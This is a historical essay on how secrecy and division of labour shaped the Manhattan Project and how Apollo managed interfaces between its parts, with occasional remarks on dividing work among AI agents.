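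The engineers formed small groups, made their own calculations and began to redesign the plant using what they had learned. When Feynman returned a few months later to check the drawings, they had tried to arrange the pipes so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. He could not read the drawings. He pointed to a symbol that he thought might be a valve or a window and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, hoping to find out which it was. The engineers traced the pipes up and down, looked at each other and told him he was right.

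Parts of this story may not be reliable. Wellerstein (2014), in *Feynman and the Bomb*, observes that Feynman's stories tend to cast him either as a lucky average Joe or as the one brilliant mind in the room, and this one does both. Galison describes a report that covers the plant building by building and a correspondence with its engineers that lasted until September 1945. The documents confirm Feynman's inspection, the meeting and Zumwalt's presence. The green liquid, the colonel at the window and the lucky valve come from Feynman's memory, as does his claim that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention. In April 1944 Oak Ridge had very little highly enriched uranium, so most of the danger still lay ahead.

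The correspondence also shows that the engineers still depended on Los Alamos after they had been told about neutrons. In November 1944 Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff was considering a set of waste tanks, which the staff called "gunk" tanks. He made his own estimate from Feynman's preliminary figures and suggested coating the tanks with cadmium. Feynman redid the calculation by asking how many of the neutrons that left one tank would return to it or be replaced by neutrons from the others. By symmetry, a tank receives as many neutrons from its neighbors as it sends them, so he could treat the room as a mirror around a single tank.

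The safe amount of uranium for each tank already allowed for surrounding water that would reflect 80 percent of the neutrons. In the room, the floor and ceilings would reflect about 40 percent and the other tanks at most 20. The total was at most about 60 percent, well below 80, so the cadmium was unnecessary. Ruhoff had known the purpose of the work and the relevant physics, and had erred on the side of caution. He lacked Feynman's practice with this kind of problem, and no change in the secrecy rules could have given him that.

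### What no single task contained

Abelson could have measured his columns for years without learning that they were worth building on a large scale. Their value depended on the trouble at Y-12, the delay at K-25 and a powerhouse with steam to spare, and the Army would not tell a Navy physicist about any of these. Similarly, the danger of a box of uranium depended on the boxes around it and on whether water could reach them. Better work on any one part would not have revealed the value or the danger, because each depended on how the parts were combined.

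Someone had to know about several parts of the project at once, and at Oak Ridge this happened partly by luck. Oppenheimer reconsidered thermal diffusion because his laboratory was short of uranium. If Feynman's story is right, Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge to correct a measuring procedure and noticed the hazard because workers happened to wheel it past him.

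## The Los Alamos computing group before and after it was told its purpose

Feynman had told the Army at Oak Ridge that nobody could follow safety rules without understanding them. He later made a similar argument about a Los Alamos group that used business machines to simulate implosion, which he took over in January 1945. The soldiers who ran the machines did not know what their numbers meant. By Feynman's account, they solved three problems in the nine months before he told them, and nine in the three months after. Of all the work in the two projects, theirs most resembles a chain of small cognitive tasks, because physicists had broken a very hard calculation into additions and multiplications that someone who knew no physics could do.

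### From an implosion to a deck of cards

The designers of the plutonium bomb had to know what would happen to its core as the explosives crushed it. They had too little plutonium to find out by trial and error, and they could solve the equations exactly only in a few special cases. The alternative was to follow the implosion in small steps. The physicists picked a row of points from the center of the bomb outwards, worked out where each would be a moment later, and repeated the process. Morgan and Archer (2021), in *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods*, give the formula that John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the laboratory, devised for this. Slightly rearranged, it is

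new radius = *R* + (*R* − *R*₀) − 3*R*²*t*²*P* / *m*

where *R* is a point's present distance from the center and *R*₀ its distance one step earlier. The length of the step is *t*, *P* is the pressure just outside the point minus the pressure just inside it, and *m* is proportional to the mass between neighboring points. If the two pressures are equal, the point keeps moving at the same speed. If the outside pressure is higher, the point ends up further in. The pressures depend on how tightly the neighboring points have squeezed the material between them, so a point's new position depends only on its own recent positions and on where its two neighbors are.

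Harlow and Nicholas Metropolis, a physicist who had helped run the group, write in *Computing & Computers* that each point in the simulated implosion had its own punch card. A deck represented the implosion at one instant, and taking it once around the machine room moved the implosion forward by one step. Each cycle used about a dozen machines, and each card spent one to five seconds at each machine.

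When the shock wave reached a boundary between two materials, the calculation became too complicated for the machines, so people worked out the next values on desk calculators and the operators put the results back into the card deck at the right place. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) explains that the simulations helped the laboratory reject a hollow plutonium core and choose the solid one that it tested in July 1945.

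### Averaging two numbers

*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) uses a simple calculation, the average (*a* + *b*)/2, to show how finely the physicists divided the work. The group used such averages to fill the gaps in a table of 1,000 cards describing how each material behaved under pressure.

The laboratory had a hand-computing group before it had any machines. Its members had the job title "computer", and Mary Frankel, their first supervisor, wrote out their instructions on sheets, with one step and a space for its result in each row. The instructions for averaging two numbers took four rows. The first two gave the locations of the numbers, the third was to add them, and the fourth was to divide the sum by two.

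On the punch-card machines the same average took eleven steps.

| Machine | Steps |
|---|---|
| Reproducing punch | 1. Read *a* from the first card. 2. Read *b* from the second card. 3. Punch *a*, *b* and the digit 5 on a third card. |
| Sorter | 4. Merge the third card into the deck. |
| Multiplier | 5. Read *a* and *b* from the third card. 6. Add them. 7. Read the 5. 8. Shift it to make 0.5. 9. Multiply the sum by 0.5. 10. Skip to the next card. 11. Punch the answer on it. |

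The digit 5 is there because the standard multiplier could not divide, so the operators had to halve numbers by multiplying them by 0.5. They also had to carry the cards from one machine to the next and wire a plug board that controlled which columns the multiplier used.

An operator could do all this without knowing what *a* and *b* measured, but the people who wrote the flow sheets and wiring diagrams had to know. The physicists Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson wrote the first implosion program in February and March 1944 with the mathematician Naomi Livesay. Livesay, the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on the machines, also trained and supervised the operators, who numbered about twenty.

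### A rehearsal with people

The program was ready before the machines arrived, so Feynman, Frankel and Nelson tried it out on the hand-computing group. The group had begun in 1943 with about a dozen volunteers, many of them scientists' wives, and eventually grew to 25 people, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps. Its members had only a vague idea of what their work was for. Kay Manley recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Computing* that she knew the work was connected with the war and would probably end the war quickly if it succeeded, and that she "didn't ask any questions."

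In the March 1944 rehearsal, each woman did a single operation. One added, another multiplied, and a third only cubed the number on an index card and passed the card on. The main aim was to find mistakes in the program, but the speed surprised Feynman. The group worked far faster than when each person did every step, and as fast as he expected the machines to work. Nobody had to switch between operations, and the whole line could work at once on different cards.

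When the machines came in April, Feynman arranged a race between them and the human computers. Archer and Lewis both say the people kept up for about two days and then tired. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (2017) reports that the people were ahead on the first day. The machines could also run for three shifts.

The rehearsal is good evidence that a line of people who each do one operation can carry out a calculation that few of them could have set up. Fatigue limited them more than ignorance did, and an AI agent would not tire the same way. But three people who understood the whole calculation had chosen every operation beforehand, and the rehearsal gave them a chance to fix their mistakes. The group also ran its more important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked results along the way. Running a calculation twice is a simple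 version of having several AI models vote on each step.

### Feynman's figures

Most of the machine operators belonged to the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, which assigned soldiers with technical ability to the project. The detachment had the highest average score of any unit on the Army's classification test, and one of the operators, John Kemeny, later helped invent the programming language BASIC. They were therefore better able than most to use an explanation of what their work was for.

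Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers to tell the operators the purpose of their work, and Feynman gave them a lecture. They learned that they were helping to fight the war and what their numbers meant, for instance that a higher pressure meant the bomb would release more energy. Feynman called the result a "complete transformation". The men worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs the group used.

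Feynman's figures imply that output rose ninefold. He remembered the group finishing three problems in nine months, but Lewis counts eight by the end of 1944, or about 0.9 a month from April to December. Archer also found that the group had been finishing less than one a month, and that it then finished twelve from April to July 1945. Feynman was therefore right about the later rate, three problems a month, but his earlier rate was much too low, and output rose a little over threefold.

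The date of the lecture is uncertain. Archer thinks it was probably in April 1945, because the group had finished no problems in March. That reasoning assumes that the lecture caused the rise in finished problems, so their timing cannot also be evidence that it did. Feynman remembered the lecture as the first thing he wanted when he took over. If he gave it in January or February, the rise came some time later.

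### What else had changed

The operators also began to run two or three problems at once. With only one deck going around the room, most machines stood idle. The operators gave each problem cards of a different color and started the decks at different times, so that one deck could be at the multiplier while another was at the sorter. Engineers now call this pipelining, and it increases the number of problems finished per month without shortening the time any single problem takes.

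A rough calculation suggests that pipelining about doubled the group's output. The average number of problems in progress equals the number finished per month multiplied by the months each one takes. Lewis says each problem later took about three weeks, and Los Alamos National Laboratory gives a slightly shorter time. The group was finishing three problems a month, so about two must have been in progress at any time. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 1.6, came from finishing each problem in about three weeks instead of the earlier average of nearly five.

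Better equipment could explain some of that second factor. In November 1944 the group began using new multipliers that IBM had built for it, which could multiply three numbers at once. Two of them could also divide. Until then, an operator who needed to divide had to match the card with another from a table of reciprocals and then multiply. Harlow and Metropolis attribute the growth in output to these machines and to working three shifts, and do not mention the lecture. The multipliers arrived too early to explain a sudden jump in April, but they make the comparison with 1944 less fair.

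The group had also changed supervisors. Feynman replaced Frankel, who by Feynman's account had caught the "computer disease" of playing with the machines. Frankel was working out how to make one print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had, while nobody supervised the operators. Lewis adds that Frankel reportedly found it hard to work with the soldiers. A more attentive supervisor might have raised output even if nobody had been told about the bomb. Feynman was also acting head of the group in April and May 1945, because Nelson had broken his leg. By Archer's account, the mathematician Richard Hamming arrived in April to help with the programming.

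The approaching bomb test also gave everyone a deadline. If Archer's and Lewis's counts are both right, the group finished only five problems in the other eight months of 1945. Most of those months came after Hiroshima, when every operator knew what the work had been for, so knowing the purpose was not enough to keep output high once the work was no longer urgent.

Lewis credits the colored cards to the soldiers and says they had the idea after Feynman told them the purpose of their work, so the lecture may have raised output partly by prompting them to look for improvements such as pipelining. But a manager who noticed the idle machines could have ordered the same change, and operators who knew nothing about bombs could have carried it out. An uninformed group mainly loses the improvements its managers fail to think of. This may be why secrecy seems to have done more harm in the computing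 group than among the calutron operators, whose job was to keep a needle steady.

Nobody gave the human computers a similar lecture, so they form a comparison group. But they worked on many kinds of problems for the whole laboratory, so their output would be hard to compare with that of a group that repeated one type of simulation.

### Ten cards around an error

The way the operators learned to repair mistakes shows most clearly what they gained from the lecture. Dust stuck to the machines' electrical contacts and caused at least one error in every three steps of the simulation. The method tolerated small errors, so the operators corrected only those in the more significant digits. At first they had to rerun the whole deck from the point of the mistake.

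Shortly before the test, Christy asked for a simulation of the final design within about a month. Feynman told him this was impossible, because the group finished so many problems only by running them side by side. Then he stopped all the other problems and asked the operators whether they could do it. They offered to work double shifts.

The group had no time to keep starting over. The operators had noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the nearby cards in the next cycle, and a few more in the cycle after that. This happens because each point in von Neumann's formula depends only on itself and its two neighbors. A mistake on card 39 reaches cards 38 to 40 after one cycle and cards 37 to 41 after two. After *k* cycles it has reached 2*k* + 1 cards, and the rest of the deck is still correct.

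So they kept running the full deck of fifty cards with the error still in it, and recomputed a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake. Ignoring handling time, ten cards go around the room about five times as fast as fifty. If the operators noticed an error three cycles late, the small deck could complete four cycles before the full deck finished its next one. By then the error would have reached nine cards, which the operators could replace and continue with almost no delay.

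To do this, they had to know which cards stood for neighboring points, how far the error had traveled and when the two decks represented the same instant. An operator told only to "multiply these two columns" would not have known any of this. But someone who knew that the cards described neighboring layers of a moving material could have invented the same repair without knowing that the material was inside a bomb. Feynman's lecture had given the operators the purpose and the meaning of the numbers together, so their success does not show which mattered more. A developer could separate the two for AI agents by explaining how each step depends on the steps around it while withholding the final goal.

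Feynman is the source for this story, and he missed much of the work. His wife had died in Albuquerque, and he was away for three days. When he came back, he found white, blue and yellow cards going around the room and protested that he had allowed only one problem. The operators told him to get out and said they would explain later. They were using the blue deck to correct an error in the white one, and the yellow deck to correct an error in the blue. Feynman was in charge and understood the physics, but he could not tell from the cards that the operators were following his rule. He left them alone, and they finished on time.

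## Who saw the whole Manhattan Project and who oversaw it

Oppenheimer had to obtain an exception to compartmentalization, the rule by which General Groves ran the Manhattan Project, before Feynman could tell the computing group what its numbers meant. Groves called the rule "the very heart of security". Each person was to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else." The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reproduces the passage of his memoir explaining the rule. Besides protecting secrets, he thought, it "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting". He wanted scientists to understand that the project existed to make a particular product, not to satisfy their curiosity.

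### Dividing up the knowledge

The Army applied the rule to almost everything. Its regulations required managers to organize employees into small teams and forbade the teams to inspect or discuss one another's work. Engineers split up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody who received a part could learn much about the whole. Suppliers had to make and assemble equipment at different locations, and plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several firms to hide what the materials were for.

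The rule was harder to apply between laboratories, because somebody had to judge in advance what each one needed. In the spring of 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos learned, somewhat by accident, of uranium hydride, a compound that for a while looked like a better bomb material than uranium metal. They could hardly have asked for the information, since they did not know about the compound. A committee that Groves had appointed to review the laboratory noticed how they had found out and recommended more systematic contact with the other sites.

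In June Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, to settle what information their two laboratories could share. They agreed to exchange only what would help the work at both. They ruled out several subjects, including the production reactors and the timetable, and named the people who could take part. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that these terms might be too strict.

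### Free discussion inside the fence

Oppenheimer won a large concession at Los Alamos after telling Groves that technical progress depended on letting scientists talk freely across their specialties, as Shapin recounts in *Loose Talk* (2021), a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. Scientists with white badges could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's progress and unsolved problems. Groves tolerated the colloquium for a different reason: he thought it existed "not so much to provide information as to maintain morale", as quoted by the management researcher Sylvain Lenfle in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011).

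The laboratory also had a smaller body, the Governing Board, to integrate its work. The board included Oppenheimer, the division heads and a few others. They used the latest nuclear measurements to set requirements for the chemists and weapon engineers, and used the engineers' results to decide what shapes of metal the metallurgists should make. A change in one group's results could therefore reach the others within days.

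This openness existed only at Los Alamos, and mostly among its scientists. The soldiers who ran the punch-card machines there worked for months before anyone told them what they were calculating. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission.

Even so, the rules were too strict for Edward Condon, an eminent physicist who had come from Westinghouse to be Oppenheimer's associate director. He left after about a month, writing that the security policy depressed him and meant attempting an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back". He thought he would be more use to the war effort at Westinghouse.

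### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, the Chicago physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realizing they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said, but the facts that someone should have put together, the "two two's," were in different compartments.

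The failure Szilard described belongs mostly to 1940 and 1941, before Groves joined the project. The civilian committee then overseeing uranium research already required strict compartmentalization, so Szilard could be right about the policy but wrong about the Army. Ord gives another reason for the lost time. British scientists had worked out that a uranium-235 bomb needed fast neutrons and sent their report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American program, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied and told Ernest Lawrence about the results directly. Secrecy made it easier for one man to hold up the report, but a more competent chairman could have passed it on under the same rules.

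Knowing sooner would also have helped only if a lack of knowledge was holding the project back. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argues that Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components. By 1944 the project was mainly waiting for its factories to produce uranium and plutonium. An earlier start would have brought the factories forward too, but the eighteen-month figure is a guess, and nobody has shown how much of the delay came from compartmentalization.

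Groves claimed the opposite, that the rule made people more efficient, but offered no evidence. His claim fits the calutron operators well but the computing group badly. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at Chicago who disliked the policy, came closest to a balanced verdict. In September 1945 he admitted that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

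### Plutonium that did not fit the gun

The value of Oppenheimer's concession became clearer in 1944, when the plan for the plutonium bomb failed. Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a plutonium gun, expecting that a uranium version would then need only minor changes. Until April, its only plutonium was tiny samples made in the Berkeley cyclotron. That month the first samples arrived from the trial reactor at Oak Ridge, and Segrè's group found that their nuclei split spontaneously about five times as often as those in the cyclotron samples. The cause was plutonium-240, which builds up the longer plutonium stays in a reactor, so the material from Hanford was likely to be worse.

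Modern figures show why no improvement to the gun could solve this. A kilogram of plutonium-240 undergoes about 480,000 spontaneous fissions a second. The bomb that Los Alamos eventually tested contained about six kilograms of plutonium. If one percent of that was plutonium-240, there would be about 29,000 fissions a second. About fourteen would occur in the half a thousandth of a second that a gun might take to join its pieces, and any one of them could start the chain reaction too early. An implosion that took five millionths of a second would allow, on average, about one seventh of a fission, so it would usually finish before any occurred.

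The group went on measuring until July, when Oppenheimer and Groves accepted that the plutonium gun would never work. The chemists at Chicago and the builders at Hanford had done what the plan required, but their plutonium was no longer suitable for the gun design. Oppenheimer planned a new organization around implosion in about two weeks, and it took effect in August. Gosling lists the main assignments. Robert Bacher led a division to design the bomb and experiment with implosion, and George Kistiakowsky led another for the explosives. Hans Bethe stayed in charge of theory, and William "Deke" Parsons took over the construction and delivery of the whole weapon.

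They could build on earlier work. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion since the spring of 1943, when almost no one else thought it was the better method, and von Neumann had improved the idea that autumn. Oppenheimer also closed the old program cautiously. He told Groves on July 18 that the new measurements might have been misinterpreted, so for a month the laboratory should remain able to return to the gun without losing more than another month.

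The reorganization moved people between jobs that had not existed when they were hired. Many of them already knew from the colloquium what implosion was for and what problems it faced, which must have helped. However, no comparable laboratory tried a similar reorganization under Groves's stricter rule, so there is no direct comparison.

The designers fixed the main features of the implosion bomb at the end of February 1945. So many doubts remained that Groves reluctantly agreed to use up scarce plutonium on a test, which succeeded in the New Mexico desert on July 16. The laboratory trusted the simpler design of the uranium gun enough to test only its parts, separately, so the first complete explosion was over Hiroshima.

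### The extra tubes at Hanford

A second surprise came in September 1944, when Hanford's first production reactor ran for some hours and then slowly lost power until it stopped. Some hours later it began to work again, then faded the same way. John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with DuPont, had worried beforehand that some product of fission might absorb neutrons. He and Enrico Fermi used the timing to identify the absorber as xenon-135, a gas with a half-life of about nine hours.

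Between six and seven of every hundred uranium-235 fissions eventually produce an atom of xenon-135. The atom then either decays harmlessly or absorbs a neutron that the chain reaction could have used. When the reactor runs steadily, the share of xenon atoms that absorb a neutron is

*σφ* / (*σφ* + *λ*)

where *φ* is the intensity of the neutrons, *σ* measures how readily xenon absorbs them, and *λ* is the rate at which it decays. In a weak reactor *φ* is small and nearly all the xenon decays first. In a powerful one the share approaches one, and the reactor loses up to six or seven neutrons for every hundred fissions. The earlier reactors had been too weak, or had run too briefly, to make the effect obvious. A test of each part of the Hanford reactor would not have revealed it either, since every part was working properly.

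The Chicago physicists had designed the reactor to hold uranium in 1,500 tubes, but DuPont's engineers had added 504 more at the corners of the block, over the objections of physicists who thought this a waste of time and money. Loading uranium into the extra tubes supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon, and by February 1945 the reactor was running at full power. If DuPont had built exactly what the physicists specified, the only fix would have been a long reconstruction.

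The engineers had not predicted xenon poisoning, but they knew from long experience that chemical plants could behave differently from the laboratory version, so they left a margin for problems they could not foresee. It is hard to get this kind of protection from people who each receive an exact specification and have to meet it as cheaply as possible.

### Building several routes at once

When Groves visited Chicago in October 1942, he asked how accurately the scientists could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said they were probably right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. Nobody could have divided the project into a reliable list of tasks at that point, because the sizes of the factories and the design of the weapon depended on facts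 that were still unmeasured.

Lenfle argues that the project succeeded under these conditions because its leaders pursued several approaches in parallel. They built plants for uranium and plutonium at the same time and worked on both the gun and implosion designs. When one method was good and another only promising, Groves's policy was to build both. Conant had explained why to Bush in May 1942, when all the methods of separating uranium looked equally good. He wrote that if the government dropped some of them, it might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

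Earlier writers on management had treated such a policy as a race in which one entrant wins and the others stop. Lenfle shows that the leaders were more flexible in 1944. They moved people from the gun design to implosion, brought back thermal diffusion after rejecting it, and joined the enrichment plants into a sequence.

A made-up example shows how much this flexibility can raise the chance of success. Suppose two bomb materials and two designs each have an independent 50 percent chance of working. If each design can use only its own material, each pair has a 25 percent chance, and the chance that at least one pair works is about 44 percent. If either material can go into either design, the project needs only one working material and one working design, and the chance rises to about 56 percent. The real case was in between, since plutonium could not go into the gun design but uranium could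 have gone into an implosion bomb.

Parallel attempts are expensive. By Ord's figures, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs, although the first bomb of each kind was ready within three days of the other. Lenfle acknowledges that wartime gave Groves almost unlimited resources. His argument is about the choice of routes, so it doesn't count against dividing up the work within a route. Once the project had settled on calutrons, it could split their operation into jobs for thousands of people who knew nothing about the alternatives.

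The policy also needed somebody who could compare the routes. Lenfle writes that it absolutely required a powerful management in charge of the entire project, and names Groves and Oppenheimer as among the few people with a view of the whole. Because they knew the alternatives, the workforce did not need to know them.

### A general with very little supervision

Few people could check Groves. In an interview with the journalist Stéphane Groueff, published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, he said he worked from a "little bit of an office" in Washington. Nichols ran Oak Ridge for him, the two shared oversight of Hanford, and Groves oversaw Los Alamos largely by himself. Until January 1945 he had no deputy ready to take his place. He appointed General Thomas Farrell only because Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, insisted, and he admitted that he should have appointed a deputy much earlier.

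Groves's formal supervisor was the Military Policy Committee. Bush sat on it, with Conant as his alternate, alongside Army general Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell. Groves wrote the minutes. The early ones recorded decisions the committee had made at the meeting. Later he added a section for decisions he had already made himself, and it grew until the minutes of the last few meetings recorded almost no decisions by the committee.

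Officials above the committee relied on it to tell them if the work was going badly. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, got a report in December 1942 and then nothing for eight months. The second report reached him too late for the conference it was meant for, and he had it put in a safe. Groves recalled only about two more, though he said that in Marshall's position, "I would have required reports from me." He had seen no reason to tell Marshall that the work was going badly, which was all he could have reported in 1943 because nobody could yet make the porous barriers for the gaseous diffusion plant.

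President Roosevelt heard about the project mainly from Bush and met Groves only once. Stimson had few dealings with Groves before the autumn of 1944, though by April 1945 they were meeting constantly. All these men knew the aim was a bomb and had the power to intervene, but they mostly lacked a regular source of information other than the people they were supposed to be overseeing.

DuPont, a contractor that had been investigated as a munitions maker after the First World War, asked for copies of the documents that empowered the Army officers to sign its contracts. In another interview at Voices of the Manhattan Project, Nichols told Groueff that the officers looked and found that they lacked the authority to satisfy the company. In April 1944 the War Department delegated the full war powers of the Secretary of War to Groves and backdated the delegation to September 1942.

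### What Congress knew

The President and Stimson hid the cost inside larger military appropriations. Shapin reports that the project's leaders feared leaks, but also feared that if too many politicians knew about the bomb, some might decide it was a waste of money. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman began to look into the project, Roosevelt asked him to stop, according to Nichols, though other accounts say Stimson made the request. Truman agreed without learning what the project was.

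By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, which was too much to hide without help. In February Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in the Speaker's office. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. All seven promised their support and got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, was less accommodating. In February 1945, having heard rumors of extravagance, he refused to approve the next funding request until the War Department let him inspect a site. Stimson persuaded him not to object in public, and in May Groves and Nichols guided Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee around Oak Ridge for two days. They came home satisfied. By then the government had spent most of the money, and the visitors had no independent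 expert with them to judge whether the plants were worth it.

Gosling calls secrecy a blessing in disguise because it freed the managers from normal political considerations. Nichols, who had benefited from that freedom, thought nobody could, or should be allowed to, keep so large a project secret in peacetime.

### Who could have stopped it

The President could have ended the project at any time, and in practice so could Stimson. Congress could have refused the money, but only seven of its members knew about the project. Nichols explained that he always kept enough money to meet the project's commitments and close it down, even when he did not have enough to finish it.

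The best occasion for reconsidering the project came in late 1944. Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for it, and that November American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having one. Groves did not announce this to the workforce. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had heard much the same from the head of his mission, and he left at the end of the year because his reason for joining no longer applied. Security officers had him keep his reason for leaving from his colleagues. He is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason, although many others had joined because they feared a German bomb.

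Early on, a few physicists judged among themselves whether the bomb could endanger everyone on earth by setting off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. They assumed the worst about every uncertain quantity, including a temperature more than a hundred times that of a fission bomb, and still found that the air would lose energy about sixty times too fast for the reaction to spread. The calculation was sound, but few of the officials responsible for the project could have checked it, and almost nobody outside the project knew that the question existed.

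### The decision to use the bomb

Roosevelt never told Truman, his vice president, about the bomb. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, Truman had to rely on advisers who had planned for years to use it. Stimson chaired an Interim Committee of officials and scientists that included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, the future Secretary of State. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised it as a Scientific Panel. Gosling records that the committee also heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman and other contractors. The committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Stimson gave Truman its conclusions on June 6.

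One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, changed his mind and asked for a warning. Britain, which had a formal veto under a 1943 agreement, consented on July 4. Groves drafted the order of July 25, which told the Air Forces to drop the first bomb after about August 3 and further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman always took responsibility for the decision, but Groves described it as one of noninterference, "a decision not to upset the existing plans". The order did not require anyone to ask the President again before the second bomb, which fell on Nagasaki on August 9. The next day, after two cities had been destroyed, Truman used his power to stop the sequence and ordered that nobody use a third bomb without his express authority.

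Compartmentalization also affected the scientists who were consulted. In June the Scientific Panel reported that it could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Oppenheimer later testified that its members "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan", including whether an invasion was inevitable. They had pooled their knowledge of the weapon, but other people had the information the panel needed to judge whether it was necessary.

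### Who was able to object

Most of the organized dissent came from Chicago, where the scientists knew about the bomb and had largely finished their part of the work. On June 11, 1945, Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard, signed a report that argued against a surprise attack. They expected that such an attack would lose the United States the trust of other countries and set off an arms race, and they proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Arthur Compton took the Franck Report to Washington the next day, after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation, and wrote in a covering note that the report had left out the lives the bomb might save.

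Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman. The final version, dated July 17, asked the President not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed it, and scientists at Oak Ridge's research laboratory drew up their own petitions, one with 67 signatures. The physicist Edward Teller received copies at Los Alamos but, after talking to Oppenheimer, did not circulate them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels to avoid a breach of security. It went through Compton and Nichols to Groves, who held it until August 1. Stimson's office then kept it, and Truman never saw it.

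Only people who already knew about the bomb could read or sign the petition. According to Shapin, Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 percent of the project's employees knew the goal before Hiroshima, which would be about 1,250 people at the peak. Ruth Huddleston and the other calutron operators were producing the uranium for the bomb, but a Chicago scientist would have committed a crime by asking for their views. Their silence is therefore no evidence that they agreed, but it would also be wrong to assume that they would have objected, since many were proud when they heard the news.

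Knowing about the bomb also didn't reliably lead people to oppose it. The scientists at Los Alamos knew the most about the weapon and objected the least. The physicist Robert Wilson organized a meeting there about the bomb's effect on civilization, but he recalled that Oppenheimer persuaded those present to carry on. A July poll of 150 Chicago scientists found that 15 percent favored using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, 46 percent favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 26 percent favored a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Secrecy kept this range of opinion from reaching the President and prevented people who didn't know about the bomb from forming any opinion of it.

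### Spies where the knowledge was

The need-to-know rule was meant to limit what any one spy could steal, and to some extent it did. Army investigators and the FBI found people passing secrets to the Soviet Union at Berkeley and Chicago, and the laboratories dismissed them. The most valuable leaks came from Los Alamos, where the investigators noticed nothing until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked in the theoretical division and understood the implosion bomb as a whole. By June 1945 he had given the Soviets a detailed description of it. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission when Fuchs was arrested in 1950, said Fuchs had been "in the middle", not "on the edge of things".

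The spies delivered what their jobs had let them see. Fuchs seems to have known little about how Hanford made plutonium. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, could supply only rough sketches of the parts he had worked near. George Koval, a Soviet agent who was never caught, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, which required access to many buildings. The plants needed someone to do that job, as Segrè and Feynman had shown when they found the danger in the storerooms, but the access needed to protect a whole plant also gave a spy enough information to betray it.

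## How Apollo fitted its parts together

Apollo's goal was public, so its managers did not have to choose between protecting a secret and letting people see enough to do their jobs. An engineer in Houston could telephone one in Alabama to ask what the other end of a cable was for. But openness alone did not make the parts fit. American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration* describes a typical case in which a fitting designed in Huntsville, Alabama, and made in California had to connect precisely with one designed in Texas and made in New York. The ground equipment at the launch site alone came to more than 34,000 items. Many parts were first brought together there, and nobody could rehearse a complete lunar landing beforehand.

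NASA divided the work among three centers. Houston was responsible for the spacecraft, Marshall in Huntsville for the Saturn rockets, and Kennedy in Florida for the launches. The way NASA divided the work probably helped the parts fit together as much as any procedure it adopted later.

### A boundary of about a hundred wires

Morris explains in *Systems Engineering & Integration and Management for Manned Space Flight Programs* that NASA put Apollo's two spacecraft project offices in Houston and its four launch vehicle project offices at Marshall, so that engineers could settle most boundaries between parts inside one center. In flight, the main boundary between the two centers' hardware was where the spacecraft sat on top of the rocket.

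George Low, who managed the spacecraft program, wrote in NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success?* (1970) that only about 100 wires connected the rocket to the spacecraft. Most of them belonged to the system that detected emergencies. There would have been fewer if the engineers had not duplicated circuits in case one failed. They also required the power for any action to come from the side where the action took place. A relay closing in the rocket could fire the motor that pulled the crew's capsule to safety, but the current came from the spacecraft's batteries, so the rocket's designers did not have to power the escape motor.

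Low's main point was that "a single man can fully understand this interface" and deal with the effects of a change on either side. He guessed that with ten times as many wires, NASA would have needed a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. He did not explain the guess, but counting combinations of wires gives similar figures. A hundred wires form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, about a hundred times as many. If engineers also have to consider wires three at a time, the number of combinations grows about a thousandfold. Most wires in a cable do not affect one another, so these counts exaggerate the work, but the work can still grow much faster than the number of wires.

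The designers had thus removed most of the need for coordination in advance. A developer splitting a job among AI agents must similarly choose where to divide it before the agents start.

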